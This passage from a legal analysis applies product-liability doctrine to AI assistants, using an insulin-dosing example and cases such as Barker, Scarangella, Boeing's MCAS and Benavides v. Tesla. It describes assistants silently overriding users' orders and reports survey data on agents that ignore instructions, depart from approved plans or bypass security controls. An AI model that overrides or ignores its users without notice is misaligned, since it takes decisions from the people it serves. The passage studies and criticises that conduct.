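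### Geistfeld's perfection tax

In a July 2026 article, Geistfeld blames the Restatement (Third) for tying malfunctions to the maker's intentions. Lawyers widely assume that section 402A originally addressed manufacturing defects. The Restatement (Third) built on that assumption by defining a manufacturing defect as a departure from the design, and therefore from what the maker manifestly intended. Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the Restatement treated malfunctions as departures from manifest intent too. Section 402A's consumer expectations test then seemed no longer necessary.

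Geistfeld argues that this reasoning fails for AI because developers usually give AI safety measures a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". An airbag's maker, by contrast, intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so if it does so and a passenger is still injured, it has not malfunctioned. When a safety measure has a goal, the developer intends the safe outcome itself, so every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent is a departure from the intended design. The developer is then strictly liable even if it designed the measure carefully and nobody could have avoided the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

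Suppose one insulin pump company trains its assistant to prevent dangerously low blood sugar, and the assistant catches 199 of every 200 dangerous orders. A competitor's pump delivers whatever the user orders. A user of each pump orders an excessive dose and passes out at the wheel. The first company's assistant departed from its intended design by missing the order, while the competitor's pump worked as intended. The competitor might still face a design defect claim, but only the first company would be strictly liable, even though its assistant catches nearly all dangerous orders.

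The tax applies only if a court treats the manufacturer's goal as the intended design, which it need not do. Carmakers presumably want their airbags to save everyone, but nobody treats that goal as the design specification. A court could decide that the intended design was a trained safety filter with the error rate the company measured before release. Herbosch also reads current law differently from Geistfeld. He argues that errors arising from AI's inherent imperfection are not manufacturing defects, and that courts typically judge them as design defects under a reasonableness standard. If he is right, Geistfeld has identified a consequence of the Restatement's wording that courts may never adopt.

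Geistfeld would return to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. He reads it as a tort warranty, a promise implied by law that a product will not malfunction in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations of safety. Unlike a contractual warranty, it protects people who did not buy the product, and the seller cannot disclaim it or avoid liability because the victim gave notice too late. On this reading, a defect depends on how the product performs rather than how it compares with a blueprint. A court would decide whether an AI safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning about the remaining dangers do not expect perfection, so harm alone does not prove a malfunction.

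Under this test, if the pump company warned users that the assistant misses 1 dangerous order in 200, a single missed order would not be a malfunction, but a rate of 1 in 20 would be. A single accident could happen at either rate, so the plaintiff would probably need data from many users. Geistfeld and other scholars had earlier proposed judging AI systems by their average performance rather than by individual failures.

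No direct reply to the July article seems to have appeared, but older objections apply to tests of this kind. If expectations depend on warnings, a company can lower the standard by warning about everything. Requiring warnings to be "adequate" is supposed to prevent this, but a court must then decide what an adequate warning would have been, which brings back the reasonableness inquiry that a strict liability test was meant to avoid. *Restatement Third, Torts*, a defence of the newer Restatement, argues more generally that reasonable consumers can expect only reasonable designs and warnings, so an objective expectations test leads back to reasonableness. Geistfeld has resisted this conclusion before. In an earlier paper, which the legal scholarship review site Jotwell praised, he argued that courts' talk of strict liability reflects real warranty principles and is not negligence in disguise.

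A further problem is that the warning to pump users never reached the pedestrian. Judging the pump by its users' expectations would let a company reduce its liability to strangers by warning users about a risk that the strangers had no chance to avoid.

Geistfeld's proposal would also need support in the states, and Clune found that many of them have moved away from consumer expectations in design cases. That shift may not block a separate test for malfunctions, but a judge who distrusts consumer expectations in design cases may also distrust them in malfunction cases. Geistfeld's historical claim is contested too. The legal scholar George Priest argued that section 402A was meant only for manufacturing defects, and Pushaw reviews the criticisms of Priest's history.

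Other scholars expect the law to move in Geistfeld's direction. Peck predicts that products with remote updates, hidden capabilities and vulnerability to hacking will lead courts to rely on reasonable consumer expectations, and that courts will soon drop the requirement of an alternative design. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) shares Geistfeld's aversion to making AI companies pay for every harm. It calls universal strict liability a "siren song", but concedes that it is hard to prove a neural network defective. In a companion paper, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that mainstream tort theory biases the analysis towards strict liability from the start.

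### Inadequate training as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch wants strict liability to apply more widely than it does under current law. He thinks developers should generally pay for the harm their AI agents cause, except when a deployer knowingly accepted the risk or when the system has large benefits for society that the developer cannot capture. Treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect would bring the law closer to this position.

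The argument depends on what counts as the product. On a broad view, the product includes the algorithm, the underlying model and the training process as well as the resulting parameters, so training is part of the design. On a narrow view, the product is only the parameters and operations that turn an input into an output. Training data then resembles a component used to manufacture them, and bad data is like weak glass in a soda bottle. Herbosch thinks the right view may depend on circumstances such as whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data as a component.

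Suppose the dosing assistant learned from thousands of patient records in which a clerical error had mixed two units of measurement for blood sugar. It therefore predicts low blood sugar when none is coming and reduces a dose that the user needed. This fits the analogy well, because the developer intended to use accurate records and something went wrong in production. How carefully the developer checked the records would be irrelevant.

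The analogy is weaker when the records are accurate but too few. If the developer chose a small dataset to save money, training went according to plan, and the plaintiff is objecting to the plan itself. Herbosch would extend the manufacturing defect category to inadequate training in general, but a court would then have to decide how much training is enough, which is a judgement about reasonableness. The plaintiff must also show that the flaw in training caused the error, since a well-trained model might have made the same one.

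### The four departures compared

The table applies each version to the dosing example, assuming that the smaller dose put the user in hospital. Each entry shows whether the departure would count as a manufacturing defect or, in the rows for section 3 and consumer expectations, as a malfunction.

| Benchmark or theory | Execution error | Unapproved means or goal | Built-in limit or refusal | Protective departure |
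|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model as the design | No | No | No | No |
| Written specification | Yes, if it requires accurate conversion | Yes, if it rules out rationing | No, if it includes the limit | No, if it tells the assistant to act on its prediction |
| Test threshold | Only if the released version falls below it | Only if the released version falls below it | No | Only if mistaken overrides exceed the permitted rate |
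| Published rules of behaviour | Usually | Probably, if the rules require the assistant to avoid surprises | No, if the rules allow the limit | Depends on the rules, especially if the assistant gave no notice |
| "Do not cause harm" as the design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 3 inference | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely, because the limit explains the event | Unlikely if the override worked as designed |
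| Consumer expectations informed by warnings | Yes, if errors are more dangerous than users expect | Probably, since few users expect rationing | Unlikely, if users knew of the limit | Yes, if mistaken overrides are more dangerous than users expect |
| Inadequate training as a defect | Yes, if poor training caused the error | Yes, if poor training caused the choice | No, if the company set the limit directly | Yes, if poor training caused the false prediction |

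A user who objects to a limit that works as intended, or to a policy of overriding orders that the assistant follows correctly, will usually have to challenge the company's decision to build the assistant that way.

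## Design defect and the choice between obeying and overriding

A user who says that the insulin assistant should have obeyed wants the opposite design from a pedestrian who says that it should have overridden the order. The company cannot satisfy both by making the assistant more obedient or more protective, because either change helps some people and injures others. Courts have dealt with such trade-offs for decades, mostly in cases about machinery.

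### Barker v. Lull and the two tests

The best-known statement of the design tests is the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on steeply sloping ground at a construction site. As he raised a load of lumber, his coworkers thought the load was starting to tip and shouted at him to jump. He did, and was hit by falling lumber. His experts testified that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The defence experts replied that seat belts would have made it more dangerous, because an operator sometimes has to get out fast. The same objection applies to a protective override, because it restrains the user whether he is right or wrong.

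The jury found for the defendants, but the court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". It held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff must prove that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, the plaintiff must prove only that the design caused the injury. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may consider how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have disadvantaged the product and the consumer.

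The court put this burden on manufacturers because most of the evidence about alternative designs is technical and in their possession. This reasoning suits AI well, since an insulin pump company can find out how often the orders its assistant flags are mistaken, while an injured user knows about only one order. In most other states the plaintiff bears the burden throughout, which includes proving a reasonable alternative design where courts follow the Restatement (Third).

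*Barker* also allows jurors to judge the design with hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The Restatement (Third) counts only foreseeable risks. If users discover after release that an assistant misreads orders from people who have just exercised, the company could argue in a Restatement state that nobody could have foreseen the problem. In California that argument would help only against a negligence claim.

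New York uses a longer list of factors, which its Court of Appeals restated in 2019 in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* Besides the product's usefulness and the availability of a safer design, jurors weigh the plaintiff's ability to avoid injury through careful use, the plaintiff's likely awareness of the danger, and the manufacturer's ability to spread the cost of an improvement. A silent override weighs against the manufacturer on two of these factors, because a user who does not know that the assistant has cut a dose is unaware of the danger and cannot avoid it by being careful.

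The tests can give different results. In an earlier California case, *Luque v. McLean* (1972), a lawn mower had an unguarded hole that anyone could see, so it was probably no more dangerous than buyers expected, but the court held that it could still be defective. In other cases, buyers may have no idea how safe a product could be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. It is uncertain whether an AI assistant belongs in that class. Anyone can tell that a pump should not deliver 4 units after accepting an order for 10, but few people could say how often a prediction of low blood sugar ought to be right.

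### What ordinary users expect of an assistant

A user might expect an assistant to obey literally, to interpret orders sensibly or to protect him from his own mistakes. If someone who always takes 10 units types 100, a literal assistant delivers 100, while a sensible one suspects a typing error. In the dosing example, the user means the 10 units he typed, so both would deliver 10, and only a protective assistant would deliver 4.

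Complaints about existing systems suggest that users mind disobedience a good deal. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reported instances of AI agents carrying out a task in a way the user did not expect. In 13.0% the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 4.2% the agent had taken a consequential step without asking, while in only 1.2% it had asked when it should have proceeded. Most of the posts came from forums for programmers and enthusiasts, and people post about what annoys them, so the percentages do not measure how often each failure happens.

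They also surveyed 73 experienced users about the failures. On a five-point scale of seriousness, users rated needless asking 1.93 on average and bypassing a security control 4.24. Only 14 to 17 users rated each failure, but the gap between the two averages is wide.

People still prefer to be asked even when the agent does well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students asked a general-purpose agent to carry out several tasks, including sending an email. They generally considered its work successful, yet all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) presented 289 American adults with hypothetical tasks from nine areas of life and found that they wanted to delegate less in physical and mental health than in travel or communication. In written answers, many respondents wanted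 the AI to do much of the work but keep people involved. However, respondents explicitly reserved approval or a final say in only 8.8% of the answers, and stressed accuracy or safety in 17.2%.

These results support sensible interpretation, with a pause before serious steps, more than either alternative. They are weak evidence about protective departures, because none of the studies described an assistant that quietly delivers less insulin than the user ordered to prevent an emergency. People might welcome such an assistant. Guide dogs learn to refuse a command to step into traffic, and their owners presumably expect them to. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends this idea to machines and argues that the scope for disobedience should match a system's level of autonomy. It notes that writing tools already correct users' errors without asking.

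The company's promises will probably matter more than general expectations about AI. If it advertises a pump that "stops lows before they happen", a user who passes out after an ordinary order can argue that the pump was less safe than he expected. The user who receives 4 units has the better claim if the company instead advertises that the pump "delivers exactly what you order".

### When overriding is safer than obeying

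A risk-utility test requires an estimate of the harm from obeying and the harm from overriding. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged order is mistaken, meaning that carrying it out would harm the user. Let *A* be the expected harm of obeying a mistaken order and *B* the expected harm of overriding a correct one. For simplicity, assume that obeying a correct order and overriding a mistaken one cause no harm.

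Obeying a flagged order then has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and overriding it costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Overriding is safer when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

The more harmful a mistaken order is compared with a wrongful override, the less certain the assistant has to be before it overrides the order. If the two harms are equal, overriding is safer only when the order is more likely than not to be mistaken. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes this threshold more generally, as a "switch" probability at which two actions have equal utility. In the simpler model of *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), the best policy is to obey every instruction that does not harm the person giving it. A real assistant needs a threshold because it has to guess which instructions are harmful.

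Suppose, using invented figures, that the pump's assistant flags 1,000 orders as likely to cause low blood sugar. Obeying a mistaken order causes $2,000 of harm on average, and overriding a correct one causes $500. Overriding therefore causes less expected harm than obeying when the probability that an order is mistaken exceeds 500 / 2,500, or 0.2.

If *p* is 0.6, 600 of the flagged orders are mistaken and 400 are correct. Obeying them all causes 600 × $2,000 = $1,200,000 of harm. Overriding them all without telling anyone causes 400 × $500 = $200,000. On these figures, silent overriding causes one-sixth as much harm as obedience, and a company that considered only these two designs would seem right to choose it.

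### Asking first as a reasonable alternative design

The company could also have built an assistant that shows the user its prediction and asks whether to go ahead. Suppose the delay costs $10 an order, or $10,000 in total, and that users confirm a tenth of the mistaken orders and drop a twentieth of the correct ones. The 60 mistaken orders that go ahead cause $120,000 of harm, and the 20 correct orders that are dropped cause $10,000. Asking therefore costs $140,000, $60,000 less than overriding silently.

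A silent override can thus be much safer than obedience and still be defective, because a court compares it with every reasonable alternative that the plaintiff can identify. The user who needed all 10 units for a large meal can propose a confirmation screen, without having to argue that the assistant should obey everyone.

*Operational Agency* (2026) connects the risk-utility test to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. It lists human oversight among the precautions an AI company might owe. In the example, asking the user to confirm adds delay costing $10,000 and reduces the harm from wrong decisions from $200,000 to $130,000. Hand's formula therefore favours a confirmation screen unless it is very expensive to build.

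The table gives the total cost of each policy for 1,000 flagged orders if *p* takes other values and everything else stays the same.

| Policy | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Override silently | $450,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Ask first | $52,500 | $140,000 | $192,500 |

When the probability that an order is mistaken is 0.1, which is below the threshold, obeying is safer than overriding. Asking is much safer than either. It costs $52,500, made up of $10,000 for delay, $20,000 for 10 mistaken orders that users confirm and $22,500 for 45 correct orders that are dropped. The obedient design could therefore be defective too, and the claim would come from the users whose mistaken orders the pump carried out, or from the people those orders harmed.

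When *p* is 0.9, the result reverses, because nearly every flagged order is mistaken and asking lets users confirm 90 of them. On these figures, asking does the least harm when *p* is between about 0.02 and 0.69. Above that range, a company could argue that asking would only let people hurt themselves, at least if harm is all that counts.

The comparison also depends on how carefully users read the question. Needless questions may irritate them, which is a minor harm compared with a hospital stay, but an assistant that asks too often may also lead users to tap "yes" without looking. At *p* = 0.6, asking is no longer better than silently overriding once users confirm more than 15% of the mistaken orders. A company that defends silent overrides by arguing that users confirm carelessly would need evidence about its own users.

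Research on AI agents provides considerable evidence that selective asking is feasible. The insulin example uses an old rule from machine learning. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarises it, a system should defer to a person when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the burden of asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a method that weighs what an agent would gain from an answer against the burden of the question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

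Existing models are less reliable without an explicit rule. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. But the same models followed explicit rules almost perfectly. That helps a plaintiff, who can propose a rule such as "never change a dose without confirmation" without having to invent a model with better judgement. A conventional program could enforce the same rule on the pump.

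Suppose the same figures described a driving assistant that suspects the driver has pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. There is no time to ask, so only the first two rows of the table apply. At *p* = 0.6 the assistant should override, and a driver who did need to accelerate would have trouble naming a safer design. At *p* = 0.1 it should obey, and a plaintiff injured by an override could propose a design with a higher threshold for overriding.

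An insulin order is rarely so urgent, and the assistant can carry out part of it while asking about the rest, which a driving assistant cannot do. It could give 4 units at once and ask about the other 6, since the pump can deliver withheld insulin later but nobody can take insulin back out of the body. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) notes that acting immediately may be best when the user can easily correct the result. Giving 4 units and asking about the rest meets that condition if the user is awake to answer. Giving 4 units without telling the user does not, and a company that designed the assistant to do so would have to explain the benefit.

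### Autonomy, other people and uncertainty

The calculation gives no weight to a person's interest in making their own decisions. One way to include it is to add a cost *V* to every override, whether or not the order was mistaken. Overriding is then preferable only when *p* > (*B* + *V*) / (*A* + *B*). If *V* is $100, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.24. If *V* is as large as *A*, the threshold reaches 1 and overriding is never justified, which is roughly the view that competent adults may always take their own risks.

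Tort law has no market price for *V*, but juries can consider it under the design tests. Under *Barker*, jurors are to consider the disadvantages of an alternative design for the consumer, and New York's factors include the product's usefulness to the individual user. A pump is less useful to its owner if he cannot rely on it to follow orders, even when it does no physical harm.

User ratings are an uncertain guide to how large *V* should be. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The paper suggests that people might come to regret some of these conversations. If a company shows a jury high satisfaction scores for its overrides, the scores are evidence that users liked the experience, but those users may not have understood what they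 gave up.

The people an override protects may also be different from those it injures. Under *Barker*, danger to bystanders counts as well as danger to users. Suppose that each mistaken order, if obeyed, also causes an average of $3,000 of harm to strangers on the road. *A* becomes $5,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.09. At *p* = 0.1, silent overriding is now safer than obeying, with $450,000 of harm rather than $500,000. But the $450,000 falls on 900 users who ordered the right dose, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Comparing the totals does not settle whether that is fair. The totals do favor asking the user, which would still cost less than either.

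*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a person should be able to reverse a machine's refusal of their command if it refused for their own safety, but that this power is harder to defend when others are in danger, because an operator might use it to protect himself at the expense of the workers around him. The insulin order can involve either kind of danger, since it mainly endangers the user if he is sitting at home but also endangers others if he is about to drive. A pump that treats these cases alike is too strict in one or too lenient in the other.

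The company may also be wrong about *p*. Suppose it estimates 0.6 from its tests, but among real users only 150 of 1,000 flagged orders are mistaken. Silent overriding then costs $425,000, compared with $300,000 for obedience and $61,250 for asking. Asking depends much less on a correct estimate, which is a strong argument for it when the company has little data.

An accurate average can hide differences between groups of users. Flagged orders might be mistaken 60% of the time overall but only 10% of the time for endurance athletes, whose readings the model misinterprets. An athlete could argue that the reasonable alternative was a separate threshold for endurance athletes. *Proactive Service Agents* makes the technical version of this point, that a fixed threshold based on probability alone is not guaranteed to be best when other features of the action vary.

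### Letting users switch overrides off

A company could leave the choice to users with a setting that turns protective overrides off. New York's rule on optional safety equipment, from the Court of Appeals' 1999 decision in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built*, may support this design. Scarangella drove a school bus for Huntington Coach, and a coworker reversed another bus into her in the company's yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded when the bus backed up. Huntington had declined it because the noise might bother the neighbours, and had told its drivers to sound the horn instead.

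The court held that the bus was not defective merely because the alarm was optional. Under its rule, a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and actually knows the device is available. There must also be normal uses in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device, and the buyer must be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it for his intended uses. When these conditions are met, the buyer can judge the risk better than the manufacturer can.

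An experienced pump user may well satisfy these conditions. He knows how his body responds to insulin and what he is about to eat, which the assistant may not. Many people already use pumps and pens that deliver whatever dose they set, so a pump that always follows the user's instructions probably has normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous. If he reads a clear explanation, turns overrides off and later gives himself too much insulin, the company has a good argument that the decision was his.

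New York courts take seriously the requirement that the buyer actually knew a safety feature was available. In a 2021 appeal, a buyer testified that he "didn't know" his truck could have come with a backup alarm, and that was enough to raise a question of fact. A setting buried in a menu, or one that a deployer changed on the user's behalf, would give the company much less protection. The user must also be able to judge the risk when he makes the choice. Low blood sugar can cause confusion, so a choice made calmly in advance deserves more weight than one made during an episode.

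The person who declines the protection is often not the one who gets hurt. Scarangella had no say in whether the bus had an alarm. In *Fasolas*, a man rented a Bobcat loader for two days and died when a small tree came through the open front of the cab. The rental company had not bought an optional door kit, which cost $800 to $1,000 for a machine that sold for about $22,000. The jury awarded $1 million. The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial against the manufacturer and distributor, holding that they could invoke the *Scarangella* rule even though the buyer was a rental company. The court reasoned that a rental company may know its customers and can control who rents a machine and for what purpose. Judge Rivera, dissenting, thought the renter was best placed to weigh the risk but had not received the information he needed.

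A hospital that buys 200 pumps and turns off overrides for all its patients resembles the rental company. On the majority's reasoning, the pump's maker could argue that the hospital understood its patients and made an informed choice, which would leave an injured patient to sue the hospital. Rivera's view fits AI better in one respect. A door kit must be bought with the machine or added later, but a software setting can be shown to each patient at almost no cost, so there is less reason to let an intermediary decide for everyone. The pedestrian is worse off still, because nobody asked him and, unlike a bus company's employee, he has no connection with the buyer.

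*Scarangella* excuses a company for leaving protection out, but it does not directly address a user injured by the protection itself. That user could point to an off switch as a reasonable alternative design that the company could have offered. If the company did offer one and he knowingly left overrides on, his claim is weaker, although he could still argue that the system should have asked before overriding him.

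### Comparing an assistant with a person or another system

A test based on alternative designs compares the overriding assistant with the assistant that the company could have built. In the example, the overriding assistant causes $200,000 of harm, while the one that asks causes $140,000. Users left to themselves would cause $1,200,000. Companies often defend AI by saying that it makes fewer mistakes than people do, which is relevant to the product's benefits but does not settle the case under this test.

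Courts hear evidence about competing products and industry standards. In *Barker*, the defence pointed out that no competing loader with a similar lifting height had stabilising arms, although its expert conceded that one manufacturer offered them as an option on a taller model. In *Fasolas*, the plaintiff's own expert admitted that the open cab complied with every industry standard. Such evidence helps show what is feasible and usual, but an entire industry can lag behind. A rival pump that asks the user for confirmation before changing a dose would be good evidence for a plaintiff. If no rival pump does this, the plaintiff can still use research such as *DelegationBench* to show that the technology exists.

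Comparison with a person is more natural in negligence, and Geistfeld would give it a larger role for some systems. In the Consumer Finance Monitor interview, he distinguished AI that is supposed to make the world safer from AI agents that simply replace human labour, such as an agent on the other side of an online transaction. He suggested, as a first approximation, holding agents that replace labour to the care of a reasonable person. A court could then evaluate an agent's behaviour without working out what happened inside the model, just as it judges people without examining their thoughts.

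The insulin assistant belongs partly to both groups, since it saves the user work and is also meant to prevent emergencies. Under a human standard, the silent override would probably still be a defect, because a careful nurse who doubted a patient's order would ask about it before giving less than half the dose. In other cases the human standard could be too lenient. If an assistant can predict low blood sugar much better than any nurse, requiring it only to match a nurse's performance would leave an available precaution unused. An AI system may also have a better overall record than people and still make errors that hardly any person would make, and jurors may find those errors harder to forgive.

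*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that strict liability like that for manufacturing defects remains viable for AI. Courts would then not need to compare designs. A company that had to pay for all the harm its assistant caused, whether by obeying or by overriding, would have an incentive to find the cheapest policy, which at *p* = 0.6 is to ask. But the rule would have to cover both kinds of harm. If the company paid only for wrongful overrides, it could avoid a $200,000 bill by having the assistant obey every order, which would leave its users with $1,200,000 of harm.

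## Cases on machines that overrode their users and machines that obeyed them

Aircraft and car makers have already faced claims over machines that overrode their users and machines that obeyed them. Pilots and drivers give orders with a control column or a pedal instead of in words, but the manufacturer still has to decide when software may override those orders.

### Boeing's MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to keep rising when it was already pointing steeply upwards, which can lead to a stall. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like earlier 737s, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

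MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It took the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from one of the plane's two sensors. If the reading was too high, it tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about nine seconds. The pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after he released the switch if the reading was still high. Pulling back on the control column, which halted automatic nose-down movement on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. To disable it, the crew had to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

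On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing then told airlines how to stop the unwanted movement. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 the following March, the pilots cut electric power to the trim system, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crashes killed 346 people, 189 on the first plane and 157 on the second.

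Boeing had not explained MCAS in the Lion Air pilots' flight manual. The company had assumed a crew would recognise the problem and react within four seconds, but a congressional inquiry found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS, a deception that kept the system out of the manuals and pilot training.

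Under that agreement Boeing had to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. A judge dismissed the criminal charge in November 2025 at the department's request, after the department and Boeing had reached a further agreement. Boeing settled most of the civil claims from the Lion Air crash privately. In the Ethiopian cases it accepted liability for compensatory damages in 2021, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Boeing admitted that an unsafe condition in the plane was a cause of the crash, and it did not blame the pilots. It may have had some grounds to do so, since American accident investigators later complained that Ethiopia's official report did not adequately cover the crew's performance. The first of these cases to reach a verdict was heard in Chicago in November 2025, and the jury only had to set the damages.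 It awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, who had worked for the United Nations.

Because Boeing conceded, the Ethiopian cases did not produce a ruling on whether MCAS was a defective design. A plaintiff would probably have proposed something like Boeing's later repair as the reasonable alternative. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises, and never tilts the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling back. Regulators let the plane fly again with MCAS still on board, so they evidently did not object to every override. The original version overruled two pilots based on one sensor, and kept overruling them after they resisted, even though their resistance was evidence that the reading might be wrong. An assistant that reduces an insulin dose, receives the same order again and reduces it again would have the same flaw.

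### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking slows a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. Sometimes the car brakes when there is no danger, for example because of a shadow, a bridge or a metal plate in the road. Drivers call this phantom braking. It can cause the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent, because the car behind may not stop in time.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. By June it had received 758. That February it also opened an inquiry into 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, and in 2024 it widened that inquiry to about 3 million vehicles. These counts are a poor guide to how often cars brake when they shouldn't. The June total for Tesla is fewer than two complaints per thousand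 cars, but most drivers whose cars brake unexpectedly don't report it to a regulator, and some who do may be mistaken about the cause.

Owners who sued over false braking have mostly sought money they say they overpaid for a faulty car. In the principal case against Nissan, a federal trial court in Tennessee allowed owners in ten states to sue as classes. An appeals court set that decision aside in November 2024. Because Nissan had changed the software over time, the appeals court wanted a more rigorous examination of whether a single answer about the defect could cover all the cars. It did not decide that the braking was sound. Honda owners brought a similar class action in California in 2018. No payment in this litigation compares with Boeing's, which is unsurprising because most of the plaintiffs were startled but not hurt.

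Software updates would cause the same trouble in a class action over an AI assistant. If a company replaced the model three times in a year, users who all complain of unwanted overrides may have used different products.

In its 2024 rule on automatic braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, NHTSA accepted that some false activation will occur. The rule requires automatic braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks, with an original deadline of September 2029. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The rule contains only two tests for false braking, so a car could pass both and still brake for a shadow. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate of the type that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g, about a quarter of the acceleration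 due to gravity, to the driver's own braking.

With some exceptions, the rule also bars manufacturers from installing a control whose sole purpose is to turn automatic braking off. But in its collision-avoidance tests, the driver releases the accelerator after the warning, so the tests do not measure what the car does if the driver keeps pressing. The driver did keep pressing in the most important trial so far about a car that obeyed its driver.

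### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which can steer and control speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

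Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not apply the emergency brakes. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee overrode it. The parties disputed whether his foot on the pedal had also disabled the emergency braking.

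The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, challenged Autopilot's design on three grounds. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, since its manual reserved the steering function for highways and limited-access roads. They also argued that Tesla should have used a better way to check that drivers were paying attention, such as a camera. Finally, they argued that the car should have braked for an obstacle outside its lane, even though McGee was pressing the accelerator.

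Only the claim about braking required the car to override its driver in the final seconds. The other two alternatives would have worked earlier, by preventing Autopilot from starting or by withdrawing it. Tesla already had a weak form of withdrawal. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, but he could restore it by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded this pattern but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

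McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Tesla argued before trial that he was the sole cause of the accident. Bloom disagreed because an injury can have more than one legal cause and the plaintiffs' experts had offered evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. She let the design and warning claims go to a jury.

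Bloom rejected the manufacturing defect claim because nobody had produced evidence that the Autopilot in McGee's car differed from the one Tesla intended to build. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and asked her to wait because experts had not settled how to classify them. She called the argument for waiting "specious". Her ruling supports the narrower view of manufacturing defects in AI, but it rested on a lack of evidence, and she did not examine what counts as the design of a trained model.

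In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

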